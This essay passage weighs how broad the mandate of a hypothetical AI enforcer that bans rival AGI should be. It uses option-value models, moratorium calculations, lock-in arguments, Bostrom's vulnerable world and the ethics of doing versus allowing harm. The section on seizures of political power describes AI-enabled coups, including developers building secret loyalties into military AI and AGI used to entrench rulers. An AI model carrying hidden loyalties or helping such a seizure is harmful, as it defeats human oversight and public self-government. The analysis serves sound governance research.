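But prohibitions can be hard to reverse too. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, examined this problem in climate policy. A government unsure about global warming may want to emit less now, in case the damage is permanent. It may also want to spend less on equipment for reducing emissions, in case the equipment proves unnecessary and the money can't be recovered. Both are ways to stay flexible, but the first requires a stricter policy and the second a looser one. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* describes the same conflict, in which irreversible damage is a reason to adopt a policy earlier and irreversible policy costs are a reason to adopt it later.

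Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives an example in which waiting is only slightly better than acting now. A government can pay $2 billion to end the emission of a pollutant. The expected benefit is $2.5 billion, so acting now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But the government can also wait ten years, see whether the damage per ton turns out low or high, and pay only if it is high. Waiting saves an expected $1.33 billion and causes an expected $1.24 billion in extra damage, so it comes out ahead by about $87 million.

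A modest change in how reversible the damage is would overturn Pindyck's recommendation to wait. He assumed that 2 per cent of the pollutant disappears naturally each year. If only 1 per cent does, the damage lasts longer, the expected cost of waiting rises to $1.49 billion, and the government should act at once.

He then returned to the original rate of decay and made the future damage more uncertain. Each ton of pollutant might cause either no damage or $40 of damage a year, instead of $10 or $30, with the same average. The advantage of waiting rises to about $506 million, because a government that acted now would regret it more if the pollutant turned out harmless. This gives some support to the argument for a narrow mandate, which starts from people's ignorance about the future. But the result assumes that nobody can recover the cost of the policy. A government that could cancel the policy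 and get much of its money back would have less reason to wait.

### No general rule

Economists have found that a cautious government cannot always rely on the rule these results might suggest, which is to favour whichever side involves permanent damage. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, examined the common claim that governments should cut emissions more if they expect better information later. Larry Epstein had given sufficient conditions for such claims in 1980. The Ulphs showed that even the simplest model of global warming does not meet those conditions, so his result cannot settle the question, and they worked out a different sufficient condition. Times Higher Education reported their claim that it might even be beneficial to increase emissions.

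Fisher and Hanemann had found a related gap in their own argument. If a lake can survive one more period of pollution before the damage becomes permanent, the government has some time to learn and still act, so the prospect of learning does not necessarily favour acting immediately. They guessed that it usually does, but said that only case studies could settle this. Such cases are the most favourable to a narrow enforcer, because people have decades to notice the effects of a practice that takes decades to become permanent.

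*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* defends the traditional view that irreversibility is a reason for caution. It concludes that this view holds more widely than economists had recognised, for example when information is worth more to people who have more flexibility. That condition seems plausible for most political questions, but we can't use it to determine whether a ban or a permission leaves more flexibility.

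The economist Charles Sims lists unrecoverable spending and political inflexibility among the things that make a policy irreversible, and notes that their combined effect is often larger than that of irreversible environmental damage. This applies more strongly to an enforcer, since voters can at least remove an ordinary government that passes a bad law.

The same problem arises with the precautionary principle, a rule in many legal systems that favours acting against risks before science has confirmed them. Sunstein (2003) argued that a strong version of the principle forbids everything, because regulation and inaction both create risks. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he defended a milder rule, under which regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size should give something up to keep the ability to prevent it later. He added that sometimes every option risks irreversible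 harm, including regulation. An enforcer that followed his rule would therefore still have to work out which choice preserves flexibility.

### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an enforcer could permanently ban a practice called X. The ban would be worth 0, since life would go on as before. If the enforcer allows X, it is equally likely to turn out good or bad. A good outcome is worth 10. If X turns out bad, people can undo it at a loss of 1, provided they realise in time. If they fail to undo it, the loss is 40.

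Let q be the chance that reflection reveals whether X is good or bad, and let r be the chance that X has by then become impossible to undo. Assume that these two events are independent and that people who learn nothing leave X in place. If X is bad, the chance that people discover this while they can still undo it is q(1−r).

The good outcome contributes 0.5 × 10, or 5. The bad outcome costs 1 with probability q(1−r) and 40 otherwise, and it also has a weight of one half. Leaving X open is therefore worth

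5 − 0.5 × [q(1−r) + 40(1 − q(1−r))] = 19.5q(1−r) − 15

The −15 is what X would be worth if nobody could undo it, and the other term is the value of being able to undo it. Leaving X open beats the ban only if q(1−r) is above about 0.77. If people have a 90 per cent chance of finding out the truth but a 20 per cent chance of finding out too late, q(1−r) is 0.72, so leaving X open is worse than the ban.

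The result depends heavily on the stakes. If failing to undo a bad X loses 10 instead of 40, leaving the question open is worth 4.5q(1−r), which is never less than the value of the ban. If people learn nothing, they break even, because they are as likely to gain 10 as to lose 10.

| q | r | q(1−r) | Value of leaving X open if failure costs 40 | Value of leaving X open if failure costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
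| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.63 | −2.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −10.1 | 1.1 |
| 0 | any | 0 | −15 | 0 |

For a larger loss from failure, L, the break-even chance of catching a bad X in time is (L − 10)/(L − 1). If the loss were 1,000, people would need to be more than 99 per cent sure of catching a bad X in time. Learning from experience is therefore a poor way to judge a practice that could end civilisation, unless people already have good reason to think it harmless. The result also depends on the starting odds. If X had an 80 per cent chance of being good, leaving it open would be no worse than the ban whatever the chance of catching a bad X, even with a loss of 40.

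More time for reflection does not always help. It should raise q, since people have longer to find out the truth, but it may also raise r, since X has longer to take hold. Suppose that ten years of reflection give q = 0.8 and r = 0.02. The chance of catching a bad X is then about 0.78, and leaving X open is slightly better than the ban. If after fifty years q is 0.95 but r is 0.25, the chance falls to about 0.71, and the ban is better. The assumption that q and r are independent may also fail. If X is a powerful persuasion technique, for example, its spread could make people less likely to recognise the harm.

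### Adding a moratorium

Comparing a permanent ban with leaving the question open is unfair to prohibitions, because the enforcer could instead choose a moratorium, which lapses unless somebody renews it. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein writes of paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in, which is what a moratorium does.

Suppose the moratorium's delay reduces the value of a good X from 10 to 9. Let s be the chance that the moratorium fails to lapse when it should, perhaps because officials like it or because nobody can change the enforcer's instructions. For simplicity, set q to 1, so that people always find out whether X is good. If X is bad, they renew the moratorium and lose nothing. If X is good, they get 9 with probability 1 − s and otherwise get nothing. The moratorium is therefore worth 0.5 × 9 × (1 − s), or 4.5(1 − s).

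With q = 1, leaving X open is worth 4.5 − 19.5r, so the moratorium is better when s is below about 4.3r. If there is a 10 per cent chance that X becomes permanent, the moratorium is better even with a 40 per cent chance that it never ends. If the chance that X becomes permanent is only 1 per cent, the moratorium is better only if the chance that it never ends is below about 4 per cent.

The factor of 4.3 arises because a bad X that nobody can undo is much worse than losing a good X to a permanent ban. If the loss from failing to undo X is instead 10, leaving it open is worth 4.5(1−r), and the moratorium is better whenever s is below r. In that version, the enforcer should choose whichever option is less likely to become permanent.

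A moratorium is less attractive if people might learn nothing before it lapses. If they then renew it, they lose only the chance of a good X. But if they let it lapse and can't undo X later, they take the original gamble after also losing something by waiting. If the loss from failure is 40, such a moratorium is better than a permanent ban only when q is above about 0.78, which is almost the same threshold as for leaving X open from the start. A fixed end date protects people from a ban that lasts too long, but setting one means assuming they will be ready by then.

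The example leaves out other drawbacks of a ban, such as inspections and the resentment of people who never agreed to it. These apply to every ban, including a temporary one, and are a reason not to impose a moratorium when r is close to zero.

### Counting prohibitions is the wrong test

An enforcer with fewer prohibitions leaves more questions open only if people can easily stop the practices it allows. If a practice soon becomes permanent, allowing it lets whoever acts first settle the question for everybody. Option value supports the choice that is easier to reverse, which may be an additional prohibition.

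The enforcer's one existing ban depends on this reasoning. Its supporters don't propose to allow rival AGI and see what happens, because they think that, in the terms of the example, r is close to 1 and failure would do enormous harm. So they can't reject every other prohibition just because it would close off a choice, and need to show that the other practices are different.

Two premises of their argument are supposed to show this. The first, that other matters can wait or that human institutions can handle them, means that r is low. The second, that each further prohibition would be very hard to undo, means that s is high. If both are true of a practice, the enforcer should leave it alone. But one can be true without the other. With the original stakes, even a moratorium three times as likely to become permanent as the practice would be the better choice. The value of s also depends on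 how people build the enforcer. It might be close to 1 for a machine with a fixed goal, and much lower for an agency whose members must vote each year to keep a rule. The agency's mandate might therefore include a practice that the machine's should exclude.

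## Which choices would close while people deliberate?

Critics of the narrow mandate think that several of the matters it leaves to people would be settled before deliberation was over. Without any vote, a group could end democracy or a company could claim the nearest stars while everyone else was still debating.

This is a factual claim, and it could be true of plagues but false of asteroids. A supporter of the narrow mandate can accept a danger if people can reverse the damage, if the danger arrives only after they have finished deliberating, or if police, courts and treaties can deal with it on their own.

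### Why this century might settle things

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that lock-in is reasonably likely this century, and at least as likely as extinction. Later generations have undone most of what conquerors and prophets tried to make permanent, but the paper gives two reasons to expect lock-in now. The first is that AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely. People would give an AGI the goal of upholding the text, store copies of the AGI in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant. The second reason is that whoever first settles distant star systems may be able to keep them forever.

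MacAskill thinks history has been changeable for reasons that may soon stop applying. He compares it to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. Rulers die, and they can't choose what their successors will believe. They also make mistakes, new inventions upset their plans, and foreign rivals defeat them. AGI could help a ruler overcome all these problems. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies.

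A group wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. A government that can secure its position for ten years can use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive event could therefore come well before anyone has the means to rule forever. He expects the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or a takeover by AI. This is his personal estimate, and he assumes that AGI is reasonably likely within the lifetime of people now alive and that it will speed up technology enormously.

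An AI enforcer would be an institution of the kind MacAskill and Assadi describe, whose constitution contains a single prohibition. If such a machine can enforce that prohibition for centuries, another machine could enforce a state religion for as long. The narrow enforcer's design therefore gives some support to the critics' argument.

### Weapons of mass death

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. For example, an atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have the weapon.

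Bostrom asks what would have happened if the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could set one off with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. The government could have closed every physics department, but sooner or later somebody would have leaked the secret or worked it out again. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. In his optimistic version, many cities are lost and the survivors live under strict surveillance without glass or electricity.

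Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing illegal things, and the world can't reliably solve its coordination problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. A narrow enforcer would end the semi-anarchic default condition only for AGI.

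Some of the devastation he has in mind is reversible. He includes any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. The Black Death killed a larger share of Europeans than that, and Europe recovered. A pathogen that killed everybody would close every question for good, but a war on the scale he describes might only set deliberation back by generations.

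Even a small risk of that kind adds up if people deliberate for long. Suppose the chance of a fatal plague were one in a thousand each year. The cumulative chance would be nearly 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. People might accept such a risk for a few decades of reflection, but they can't if they want the long reflection to last for millennia.

Ordinary institutions can screen the staff of dangerous laboratories, require licences for amateur biologists, and have a few closely watched companies sell DNA to order, so that nobody needs their own synthesis machine. These measures work while an attack still takes scarce equipment or skill. Deterrence does little against attackers who don't mind being caught. Persuading them not to attack would not help much either. Bostrom guesses that halving their number might reduce the risk from easily made weapons by only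 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive the next such weapon will be, and a single attacker with the worst of them is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Bostrom concludes that only intensive policing could give a vulnerable world general protection from dangerous individuals. In one scenario, everyone wears a necklace of cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Bostrom says little about the drawbacks, which he thinks readers already know. A simple recipe for a dangerous invention could spread faster than a state could build the system, so sometimes the system would have to exist before the invention. Waiting until the danger was clear would then leave too little time to build it.

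Surveillance inside each country does nothing about states that have their own reasons to strike first. Bostrom wants much stronger global governance to deal with that problem. A worldwide enforcer could provide it, but a mandate limited to preventing rival AGI would forbid it from doing so.

The case for adding weapons to the mandate is therefore strong for a pathogen that could kill nearly everyone and that a small group could make from common materials. It is weaker for nuclear weapons, which institutions have so far kept out of private hands. But if the only remedy is to watch everybody all the time, as with the necklace, it could also do lasting damage to free deliberation, which is a lot to risk for protection against a weapon that nobody may ever invent.

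### Seizures of political power

Dictators have always needed many people to obey them, and regimes have fallen when soldiers refused to shoot. An AI that did the soldiers' work and obeyed one person would remove this check. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could replace their staff with AI loyal only to them. A developer could build secret loyalties into systems that an army later uses. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI exceptionally good at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers.

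A ban on rival AGI would block some of this. A ruler who wanted to replace the whole civil service would need AGI. Replacing riot police may be easier, since a drone that hunts protesters needs to recognise and follow people but doesn't need to draft a budget. Somebody could also hide a loyalty in a fairly limited system, if the army trusts it with weapons. A coup by drones may therefore be possible with AI that the ban allows.

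Such a regime would be less permanent than the one MacAskill fears, because its ruler would still grow old, depend on fallible deputies and face foreign states. But rulers have done irreversible things with much simpler technology. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, in 1209. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. A dictator or ruling party that survives until the ban on AGI ends can also then use AGI to stay in power, a worry known as lock-in escape velocity.

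A legislature can guard against a coup by requiring military AI to obey the law over any commander and by having outsiders inspect it for hidden loyalties. It has to do this beforehand, because it may no longer exist after a successful coup. Other countries would still exist, though, and for most of history that has been enough to keep the world's political future open. A coup in one middling country is a disaster for its people, but it hardly justifies giving a worldwide enforcer the power to choose governments.

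A coup in the country or company that runs the enforcer is different because it threatens the enforcer's own chain of command. A supporter of the narrow mandate can say that protecting this chain is part of preventing rival AGI, so the mandate stays narrow. But the enforcer would then have to recognise a coup against its operators. If a president postpones an election and orders the enforcer to carry on as before, it has to decide whether he is still the president, which is a political judgement that even a narrow enforcer could hardly avoid.

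### The legal status of digital minds

MacAskill expects the vast majority of the beings people create in future to be AIs, whose preferences their makers will choose. Giving these AIs rights could be hard to reverse. If every copy of a digital mind had a vote, power would pass to the minds that copied themselves fastest, and a parliament could not easily take the vote away from the majority that had elected it.

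The opposite mistake is to create billions of beings that can suffer and treat them as property. A later generation could free them, so refusing rights leaves the legal question more open than granting them does. But that generation could never make up for what the beings had already suffered, which might have been terrible. The legal question would not stay completely open either, because the owners would grow rich and fight any change, as slaveholders did. They could also train the beings to say they enjoyed their work, which would make the truth harder to learn.

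A ban on AGI doesn't necessarily postpone the problem. A mouse presumably has feelings even though it can't do intellectual work, and an AI system might also have feelings well before it counted as AGI. Companies could make as many such systems as they liked. Large numbers of self-governing digital voters are a more distant prospect, since they would have to be about as capable as people.

Legislatures grant and withdraw legal status all the time, and different countries could try different rules, so an enforcer is less necessary here than for plagues. But a country with few scruples about its digital workers might grow faster than its neighbours and tempt them to copy it. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that treaties on digital rights should require states to reauthorise them, so that an early answer doesn't become permanent by default. States could do this without an enforcer, at least while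 digital minds are few and their owners are not yet powerful.

### First claims to space

MacAskill and Assadi give several reasons why star systems may be defence-dominant, meaning much easier to hold than to conquer. An attacker would have to cross an enormous distance and hit targets light years away. The defender could surround the system with dust, which would wreck anything arriving at close to the speed of light, or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker had come for. If they are right, the first division of the stars could last as long as anyone exists to own them.

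The outcome would then depend heavily on how the stars were divided. "Finders keepers" would give them to whoever was strongest when settlement began, and an auction would give them to whoever was richest then. The race could also be short. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total output. If a group launched first at nearly the speed of light, no court could call its ships back, and rivals would find it almost impossible to catch them.

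All this is conjecture, as nobody has ever defended a star system. The argument is also weaker inside the solar system, where rivals can reach the Moon and the asteroids within months or years, making a claim easier to challenge. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming such places as territory, but it provides no force to stop one that tries.

Some advantages in space might not depend on AGI. On Forethought's podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They also asked whether the country could then keep rivals out of space with the orbital interceptors planned for its Golden Dome missile defence, and how those rivals might fight back. A country that kept a launch monopoly until interstellar travel became possible would be the first to travel to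 other stars, though that is far from owning the galaxy.

Claiming distant stars is probably the hardest of these choices to reverse, and also the furthest in the future. States have time to negotiate until somebody can build a self-sustaining industry off the Earth, but that time runs out once ships leave for those stars.

### What an extra prohibition is worth

A supporter of the narrow mandate could accept much of this and reply that AGI might end everything, while a badly divided galaxy would still be full of life. Bostrom once proposed a similar rule of thumb, called Maxipok, that anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Maxipok doesn't quite support the narrow mandate, because the enforcer would also have to ban plagues that could wipe out humanity. But an enforcer following it would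 ignore most lesser harms.

MacAskill and Assadi wrote *Beyond Existential Risk* to refute Maxipok. They think it depends on an assumption they call Dichotomy, that almost all possible futures are either close to worthless or extremely good, and that nothing people do can produce one in between. They consider three arguments for it:

- Any civilisation that is good enough might gradually become nearly as good as possible, much as a planet captures whatever comes near it. They reply that an immortal dictator might never find out what is good, or might find out and not care.
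- Value might have an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would come close to. But suffering doesn't seem to have a lower limit, so futures could still vary from fine to appalling.
- The best use of resources might be so much better than all others that only a future devoted to it counts for anything. They are undecided about this. Even if it is true, different groups may control different parts of space, and the future would be better or worse depending on how much of it the best groups control.

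They add that someone unsure whether Dichotomy is true should usually expect a spread of possible outcomes, many of them between the extremes. If they are right, a permanent loss of a few per cent is worth preventing, because the loss would apply to all of a very long future.

To compare such losses with the risk of catastrophe, they divide the value of an action into two parts:

change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

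P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The action is x, and b is a baseline in which the actor wastes the time or money instead. The first part is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if people avoid catastrophe.

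Their main example is a world in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. If governments form a strong world government, the risk of extinction this century falls from 1 per cent to zero. But the world government also permanently reduces cultural and moral diversity and increases authoritarian control, which makes the future 5 per cent less valuable at all later times. If a catastrophe is worth 0 and an unspoiled future is worth 1, the existential impact is 0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, so the world is worse off by 0.04. Under Maxipok, governments should still form the world government, because it reduces existential risk.

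This example favours a small mandate, because it shows that a measure can reduce the risk of extinction and still do more harm than good. The formula can also favour an extra prohibition. Suppose that without the prohibition, some group will seize power or territory and make the future 5 per cent less valuable, and that the prohibition prevents this without side effects. The chance of survival stays at 99 per cent, so the gain is 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.05.

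| Action | Chance of survival | Value of the future if people survive | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong world government | 0.99 → 1 | 1 → 0.95 | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Prohibition that prevents a 5 per cent loss | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.95 → 1 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Ban on bioweapons that costs 0.5 per cent | 0.99 → 1 | 1 → 0.995 | +0.01 | −0.005 | +0.005 |

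The last row shows a milder version of the world government. If an enforcer could remove the same risk with inspections that reduced the future's value by only half a per cent, the ban would be worth having. The result in the first row depends on the 5 per cent figure, which MacAskill and Assadi simply assume.

Their example also covers only one century of risk. If terrorists had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in each of the next ten centuries, humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving all ten. A government that permanently ended the danger would then be better than the status quo by about 0.05, even after the 5 per cent loss. So the case against it depends on the danger passing, for instance because somebody invents a good defence. Bostrom warns that there may be no possible defence against some weapons, which would leave the world permanently vulnerable.

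The result in the second row is just as easy to reverse. If the seizure had only a one in ten chance, the expected loss would be half a per cent, and a prohibition that did more damage than that would not be worth it. The designers of an enforcer would have to guess at these numbers, and they might well be wrong even about whether the total is positive or negative.

Much also depends on the baseline. In the example, governments choose between a strong world government and none. But by the time anyone considers an extra prohibition, the enforcer would already exist, and much of the loss of independence would already have happened. The prohibition should then be judged by how much more independence people who already accept inspections of data centres would lose if biology laboratories were inspected too.

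### Which decisions can wait for better deciders

It seems sensible to leave as much as possible to people who will judge better later or have aligned AI to help them, except where a problem or its solution can't wait. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss these exceptions in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). An intelligence explosion is a very fast increase in AI's abilities once AI does the research that improves it. They agree that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the problems that follow, but not those that arrive before it does. Some solutions are also available only to people who start early, such as agreements to share power after AGI and reforms of slow institutions.

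While nobody knows which country will get AGI first, each country gains from a promise that the winner will share power. Once a country has won, it has much less reason to make that promise, however wise its advisers are. An enforcer creates the same problem, so states that want a say in what it may do should get one before anybody switches it on.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also want people to start designing institutions for the rights of digital beings and for property claims in space. People can do this without settling those questions now. Humanity could take a thousand years to decide how to divide the galaxies, as long as nobody divides them in the meantime. So people often need an interim rule well before they need a final answer. An enforcer with a narrow mandate would leave the interim rule to human institutions too, which is reasonable if they can enforce it. They might manage to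 enforce a rule on a few states with rockets, but they are much less likely to succeed with every skilled biologist in the world.

### Does a ban on AGI delay the rest?

Much of the critics' argument assumes that AGI has arrived and is quickly transforming everything. In a LessWrong post, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill wrote that these issues may seem far off but that the intelligence and industrial explosions bring them close. He thought there was more than a one in three chance of an intelligence explosion beginning within ten years. The industrial explosion would follow, as robots built factories that built more robots. But a supporter of the narrow mandate can say that if the enforcer keeps AGI from arriving, most of these dangers are far off again, and people can deliberate first.

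This is a good reply, and it may be nearly complete for distant stars, since without AGI nobody is likely to send self-building colonies there for a long time. The ban would also postpone rulers who copy their own minds, a loyal AI civil service and huge populations of digital citizens. If it holds back technology in general, it would also postpone some weapons, such as machines that assemble dangerous materials atom by atom. Some deliberation could finish before any of these arrived, but a reflection lasting a million years would not.

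Engineered pathogens are the main exception, because they depend on biotechnology that already exists and is steadily improving, perhaps with help from AI that the ban allows. A ban on AGI might slow this work, but it would also slow vaccines and the detection of outbreaks, whereas Bostrom himself advises delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. A ban would also do little to prevent a coup with drones, or to stop one country from gaining a lead in rocket launches through ordinary engineering. Laws on AI systems that might have feelings could also come under pressure well before AGI.

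The dangers that the ban postpones will return when it ends. If people then release AGI all at once, without first making agreements or building institutions, they will face loyal AI armies, digital voters and a race to claim other star systems within a few years of one another.

A greater weakness is that the enforcer may itself be an AGI, or may let others use one. The mandate doesn't limit how much anyone uses a permitted AGI. The AGI's owners could run a million copies of it to design medicines, factories and spacecraft, and technology would then advance about as fast as in an open race. The supporter's reply would fail for everything it had seemed to cover, and the owners would have an enormous lead over everyone else.

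Even supporters of the stable period want to use AI in ways that might bring other dangers sooner. Bensinger would set fast copies of human minds to work on the long reflection, but the copies could also do engineering, and somebody would have to stop them from doing it or selling the results. If the copies only did philosophy, or if the enforcer only enforced the ban, the other dangers would mostly remain distant. But if the copies also designed weapons or spacecraft, people might face a century's worth of new technology before the reflection was finished.

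Wide use would also bring benefits. AI could detect new pathogens early, help states check that their rivals were keeping a treaty, and design protective equipment. The owners could follow Bostrom's advice and use it for defences first, but a mandate that only forbids rival AGI wouldn't require them to. To be sure of the delay, the enforcer's founders would have to add a second prohibition, limiting what the owners may do with their own machine.

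## Is an enforcer responsible for harms it could prevent but does not?

Critics of the narrow mandate also argue that an enforcer able to stop a harm anywhere on Earth makes a moral choice whenever it lets that harm happen, and cannot call the choice neutral. Suppose its inspectors are looking for a secret AGI project and come across a militia preparing to massacre a town. They could stop the militia within an hour, but their mandate covers only AGI. If they drove on, most people would blame somebody for letting the massacre happen.

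If the enforcer is an AI, blaming it may not make sense. The responsibility would then lie with the founders who wrote its mandate and anyone who still gives it orders.

### Doing harm and allowing it

A supporter of the narrow mandate can reply that the militia does the killing and the enforcer merely allows it. Many philosophers think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Adam Hosein's *Doing, Allowing, and the State* (2011) describes a standard example. Five people are drowning, and you can reach them in time only by driving over someone who has fallen on the road and broken his leg. It seems wrong to kill him, even though five people will die if you don't. If letting people die were as bad as killing them, you ought to drive on.

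The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* compares competing accounts of the difference between doing harm and allowing it. On Philippa Foot's account, people do harm if they start a harmful sequence of events or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm if they remove a barrier that would have stopped the sequence, or if they fail to step in. Foot connected this distinction to rights, arguing that a right against interference is usually stronger than a right to help, so violating it takes more justification. On her account, the militia would do harm and the inspectors would allow it.

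Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, based the distinction on whether someone's most direct contribution to a harm is an action or a failure to act. He thought a person's body would not really be their own if others could destroy it whenever they had more to gain than that person had to lose. But he also thought people can kill by doing nothing. In his example, you are on a train, hurrying to rescue some drowning people, and you see somebody tied to the track ahead. If you could stop the train but let it run on because you want to arrive, Quinn says you kill that person, because the train is acting for you. An enforcer's founders could be in the same position. If they sent out machines to melt processors, and let them continue after learning that the machines were also destroying hospital equipment, the founders could not say they had merely allowed the patients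 to die.

The distinction between doing and allowing harm doesn't excuse every harm an enforcer allows. Quinn noted that the police need less justification to enter your home than an ordinary citizen does, yet a police break-in without any justification is at least as bad as a citizen's. Similarly, an enforcer may need less reason to stand by than to attack somebody, but still be badly wrong to stand by for no reason.

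James Rachels doubted that the distinction matters in itself. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones was just as bad. Shelly Kagan replied that a factor may make no difference in one pair of cases and a large difference in another. Jonathan Bennett argued that killing usually seems worse because it is usually easier to avoid killing someone than to save someone. If he is right, an enforcer strong enough to save the town with almost no effort has a weaker excuse for not doing so. The inspectors are still better than Jones in one way, since they don't want anybody to die.

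So the distinction helps the supporter justify a limit on what the enforcer may do to innocent people to prevent a larger harm. It does much less to justify the inspectors driving on when they could stop the militia without hurting bystanders.

### A choice between two mandates

Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule think that governments cannot rely on the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), they assume for the sake of argument that each execution prevents about 18 murders, as one study had estimated. Other researchers strongly dispute such findings. Sunstein and Vermeule imagine a government choosing between two packages of policies against murder. Package A contains prison sentences and programmes to stop prisoners from reoffending, and Package B adds the death penalty. They argue that a government that chooses A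 is acting just as much as one that chooses B, and that on their assumption it knows more people will be murdered.

Sunstein and Vermeule compare a government to an absolute monarch who has defined murder, limited self-defence and set every criminal sentence. When her subjects kill each other, she says that as a private person she is free not to intervene. Sunstein and Vermeule find this absurd, because she has already made the rules that affect how often people kill. Individuals may have a better excuse, because they would have little life of their own if they had to prevent every harm they could. Officials can't complain that a duty to protect citizens from violence intrudes on their private liberty, and an enforcer couldn't either.

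But the monarch has made all the rules about killing, whereas a narrow enforcer makes one rule, about AGI. Sunstein and Vermeule's argument concerns people who have regulatory authority over others. Illinois has that authority over murders in Chicago, and the enforcer doesn't. The argument therefore applies only loosely to the people who run a narrow enforcer.

It applies much better to the founders. They must choose between a mandate that covers only AGI and a longer one that also covers, say, engineered plagues, which is much like choosing between packages A and B. If they choose the shorter mandate, they can't say that they never made a decision about plagues, though it may still have been the right decision. Sunstein and Vermeule say that rejecting the distinction only begins the analysis. A government may build a large highway, for example, even though it knows that some workers will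 die. The founders could similarly argue that the longer mandate would do more harm than good, but they would have to make that argument.

In *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, Carol Steiker (2005) objects to extending the premise that governments are a special kind of moral agent from regulation to punishment, though she does not dispute the general premise. She argues that an executioner kills on purpose, while a government that fails to deter a murder is at worst reckless or knowingly allows it. Punishments can also be unjust in ways that other harms are not. Steiker doubts that Sunstein and Vermeule could explain why a state should not brutally harm an offender's innocent relatives if doing so prevented enough crime.

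Her reply would count against an enforcer that executed people it suspected of planning a coup. It counts for little against one that inspected biology laboratories and closed the dangerous ones, because that is regulation, and she doesn't dispute the premise when it is applied to regulation. Supporters of a narrow mandate can use her objection to brutal methods, but it doesn't help them argue that the mandate should exclude preventing plagues.

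Hosein defends the distinction for states as well as individuals. He thinks a police officer may not drive over the injured man to save the five swimmers either. A state without the death penalty may have more murders, but the murderers commit them. Churches, banks and sports clubs also make decisions that affect who gets killed, usually by changing where people are and when, but nobody calls these organizations accomplices. A government becomes an accomplice by doing something more specific, as Sudan's did when it armed the Janjaweed militias for their raids in Darfur. By contrast, Youngjae Lee argues in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State* that the usual distinctions are not enough to absolve a state of the innocent deaths that result from its policies.

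On Hosein's view, the founders would not be killing anyone by choosing a short mandate, but they could still be at fault for failing to help. He accepts that states have a duty to protect people and denies only that it outweighs the duty not to harm them.

### Neutral aims and unequal effects

The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale made a related point about markets in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923). He thought that a government intervenes in the economy all the time even if it only protects property and enforces contracts, which people often describe as leaving the economy alone. The law stops a hungry man from taking food that belongs to someone else. Unless he can grow his own, he has to work for pay, and he must bargain with employers whose property the law protects. He takes a job because of rules that officials enforce, even though no official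 has ordered him to take it.

A ban on rival AGI also changes people's bargaining power. A small country that had counted on AGI to catch up with a larger neighbour would lose that hope. The companies with the best permitted AI would gain, since nobody could overtake them by building something better. Hale's argument implies that the enforcer is partly responsible for these results. It less clearly implies that the enforcer is responsible for a famine or a land seizure in a country whose own government writes and enforces the property laws.

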